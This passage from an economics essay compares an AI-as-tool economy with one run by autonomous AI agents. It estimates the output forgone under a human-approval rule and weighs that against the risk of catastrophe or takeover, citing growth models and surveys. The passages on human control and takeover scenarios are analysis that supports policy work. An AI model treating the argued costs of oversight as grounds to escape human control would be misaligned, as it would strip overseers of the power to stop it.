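The comparison omits an economy where agents do the work and people approve it. Suppose each agent does one person's work and a reviewer can approve the work of ten agents, as in the earlier example of an expert who checks every job. If 13 percent of workers became reviewers, the economy would have about 2.2 times as much labour. With the same capital and technology, it would produce about 1.65 times as much, which matches the typical Agent World. To match the average ratio of 3.55, two thirds of the workforce would have to be reviewers. Adding this case would greatly shrink the gap in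 typical runs, but much less in the extreme ones, where there are far more agents than people could review.

The model also understates output in Tool World because its tools do nothing for people who produce goods and services. A programmer or customer support worker who gets faster with AI does not raise output in the model, so tools make the economy only 3 percent richer after 20 years. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists estimates that AI will raise GDP by about 1 to 45 percent, mostly within a decade, while replacing workers only partly. Those estimates combine assisted and automated work, but many are far above 3 percent.

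*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which output nearly doubles in 20 years as AI makes workers more productive and speeds up innovation. Tool World's output rises by about half over the same period. If better tools doubled Tool World's output instead, the typical Agent World's output would be about a quarter larger than Tool World's, assuming that Agent World gained nothing from those tools.

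The limit on tools in research has a similar effect. Sytsma assumes that tools can raise a researcher's output only once, by at most 90 percent. In the earlier example where tools make researchers 10 percent more productive every year, technology is about 25 percent higher after 20 years than it would be without the tools. If Tool World's output were 25 percent higher instead of 3 percent, the typical ratio would fall from 1.65 to about 1.36.

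Agent World probably grows too fast because it assumes agents can replace people perfectly. If some physical or personal work still needed people and σ were well below one, output would approach a ceiling. One ceiling calculated earlier, for an economy where people can change jobs, was 8.5 times present output. The average Agent World reaches only about 5.3 times its 2025 output, so that ceiling would slow its growth but not stop it. The same ceiling would rule out the runs that end hundreds or thousands of times larger. Imperfect substitution would therefore reduce the mean much more than the median.

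Sytsma may also make discovery too easy. His research equation has an exponent of 0.45 on technology, which corresponds to a β of 0.55 in the notation used earlier, compared with a working figure of 3. If he meant the exponent to be negative, as his description suggests, β would still be only 1.45. A permanent tenfold increase in research eventually multiplies technology by 66 when β is 0.55 and by 2.15 when β is 3. The low figure favours Agent World because it has far more researchers.

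Finally, Sytsma assumes that agents are safe. Accidents, monitoring and shutdowns would reduce Agent World's output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that human decisions hold back growth unless AI takes over, so none of its scenarios has both human control and a massive acceleration. On that assumption, a safe Agent World could not exist, and avoiding a takeover would mean giving up the extra output. The assumption is too strong if people can safely delegate most ordinary decisions while keeping the power to stop the system.

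Some of Sytsma's other choices lower the estimate of forgone output. AI could become far more efficient than the brain, or governments could invest more than 10 percent of GDP in computing. The comparison also stops in 2045, when the gap is still widening.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* offers a rough check on these figures. It surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario close to Agent World, in which AI in 2030 runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

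If the scenario happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2050, compared with 2.5 percent in a forecast that assumed no scenario. The faster rate would make the American economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than the slower one. The economists did not expect even faster growth because of slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the fact that no developed economy had sustained double-digit growth. They were very unsure, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

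The 25 percent figure does not measure the output lost under a tool-only rule, because the slower forecast includes some chance of rapid progress and neither forecast restricts how people use AI. The economists also answered before AI's results in mathematics that autumn. Even so, their answers suggest that many specialists would find Sytsma's median plausible only as a high estimate. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, reserving some tasks for people barely reduces output for about 75 years.

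### What control would have to be worth

Sytsma asks how large the benefits of Tool World, in safety or anything else, would have to be to make up for its lower output. He adds up each economy's output through 2045 and discounts it by 8 percent a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts as 21 cents. To account for risk aversion, he then finds the guaranteed amount that a planner would value as highly as the whole uncertain range.

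| Aversion to risk (coefficient) | Benefit needed, as a multiple of 2025 GDP | As a share of Tool World's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 10% |

A cautious planner needs a smaller benefit to give up Agent World because much of Agent World's advantage comes from unlikely booms. At a risk-aversion coefficient of 10, the planner cares mostly about the poorest outcomes, where the two economies are most alike.

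Sytsma calls even the lower threshold modest, since preventing human extinction would be worth far more than 1.2 years of GDP. But the relevant benefit is how much the rule reduces the risk. If it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, avoiding that catastrophe would have to be worth 120 times annual GDP to justify the loss. If people complied by approving decisions without reviewing them, the rule might not lower the chance at all.

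The threshold also depends heavily on the discount rate and the horizon. The following table shows the output forgone, in multiples of 2025 GDP, if the two economies grow at their median rates of 2.0 and 4.6 percent.

| Discount rate | Through 2045 | Through 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 19 |
| 3% | 5.5 | 37 |

An 8 percent discount rate gives very little weight to people who will live after 2045. At 3 percent, the loss through 2075 is more than 12 times the loss through 2045 at 8 percent. If agents kept raising growth forever, the total loss at 3 percent would be infinite, because output would grow faster than the discount rate shrinks it.

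Sytsma extends the horizon in a footnote, keeping the discount rate at 8 percent, and finds that the benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP. His method works only where growth stays below the discount rate, so it can't value a boom that continues at more than 8 percent a year. If the growth gap persists, a permanent rule therefore needs a much stronger justification than a 20-year rule. Aguirre's proposal to wait and build AGI later would avoid most of the long-run loss, provided the wait ended.

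Sytsma also estimates the value of bringing the takeoff forward by a year. At an 8 percent discount rate, the median is 60 percent of 2025 GDP, the fifth percentile is 20 percent, and the 95th is 380 percent. The calculation moves the whole path of output forward by a year, so it counts ordinary growth as well as growth from AI. By the same formula, an economy with no AI would gain nearly 20 percent of GDP, so about a third of the median is unrelated to agents.

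Sytsma infers from the 60 percent figure that each month of delay costs 5 percent of GDP, so a delay of more than 24 months would cost more than the 1.2 times GDP that justifies Tool World. That can't be right, because a two-year delay must cost less than doing without agents until 2045. Sytsma compares a gain in the median run with a threshold for an extremely cautious planner.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

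Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) includes the danger that Sytsma leaves out. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life starts out worth about 6 years of consumption.

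How soon it reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who are already rich. If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start at either value of γ.

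In a second model, Jones assumes that society risks extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the same as Tool World's average growth. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking. The column for 4.6 percent applies Jones's formula to Sytsma's median growth rate for Agent World.

| γ | 4.6% growth | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
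|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 15% | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, today's consumption gives people a well-being of 6 on Jones's scale and infinite consumption would give them 7, so even a singularity justifies only a small risk. Whether Agent World would be twice or a thousand times as rich as Tool World matters a great deal if γ is close to 1, but hardly at all if γ is 2 or more.

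Longer lives change the answer far more than extra consumption does. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and a longer life does not lose its value as people get richer. Delayed medicine could therefore be the most important loss under a tool-only rule, and Aguirre concedes that it would be a real one. But the loss is only the difference between the two economies, so if the need for patients and treatment time delays new drugs in both, agents would save fewer lives than the last column implies.

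In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and an immediate singularity, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would be a greater loss. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is similarly tolerant of risk when counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Counting future people could reverse this conclusion.

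Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower every figure in the table. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. That possibility favours a temporary restriction over both a permanent ban and immediate use.

### What GDP leaves out

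GDP may exaggerate the loss because it counts investment as well as consumption. Suppose Tool World invests 25 percent of its output and Agent World invests 35 percent, with the extra money going to computing. If Agent World's output were 1.65 times Tool World's, its consumption would be only 1.43 times as high. The extra investment would raise consumption later if growth continued.

GDP also misses much of the benefit people get from using AI tools at home without paying for them. Korinek and colleagues note that uses such as learning a language or understanding a diagnosis lie largely outside GDP. Agents could provide unpaid benefits too, so the omission makes the comparison less certain without clearly favouring either economy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), a review of the research, repeats Acemoglu's warning that cost savings are not the same as gains in welfare.

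Who receives the output also matters. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the least knowledgeable people earn more when AI can only advise, although total output is lower. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI advanced rapidly. An average gain of 65 percent could leave many people no better off unless governments or owners shared it.

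Some supporters of tool AI reject the comparison. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for an economy that does not depend on growth, and supports tools because they extend what people can do and leave them in charge. On this view, the ability to make decisions is part of what an economy should provide. This is a reason to accept lower output, but it does not reduce the loss. Poorer countries, where extra consumption is worth most, would have the strongest reason to object.

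### If only some countries adopt the rule

Sytsma models a single advanced economy with no trade. If two economies of equal size grew at his median rates and only one used agents, the one without agents would be about 60 percent as large as the other by 2045. That would weaken its position in the world even if its people kept getting richer.

A country with a tool-only rule could narrow the gap by importing cheap goods that agents made abroad and adopting technologies that they discovered. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a leading country could leave all others behind only if it had more than half of world output and made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It also predicts that much manufacturing will stay in other countries, which have most of the world's workers and factories. A restricted country with good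 factories could still sell to an economy full of agents.

A country that requires a human in every decision loop can copy a new battery invented elsewhere, but its rule prevents it from copying the workforce of AI agents that designed the battery. Technology may also spread slowly. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*.

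Imports would also weaken the rule. A firm that had to approve every step of a drug's design could instead buy a finished design from a country where agents worked alone. People would still approve the drug's use, but agents abroad would have made the design decisions. Banning such imports would restore human control over those decisions but raise the cost of the rule.

A country that leads in AI would also risk losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that stops developing AI while a rival six months behind continues, with numbers chosen so that the rival overtakes it after about a year. A tool-only rule would be less drastic, because the leader could keep developing AI while restricting its use. But the leader would lose some of the revenue and research that agents provide, and governments would face the same pressure to use agents that Gwern expects firms to face.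 If the main AI powers adopted the rule together, none would fall behind the others, but all would forgo the discoveries that agents might have made and could not copy them from another country.
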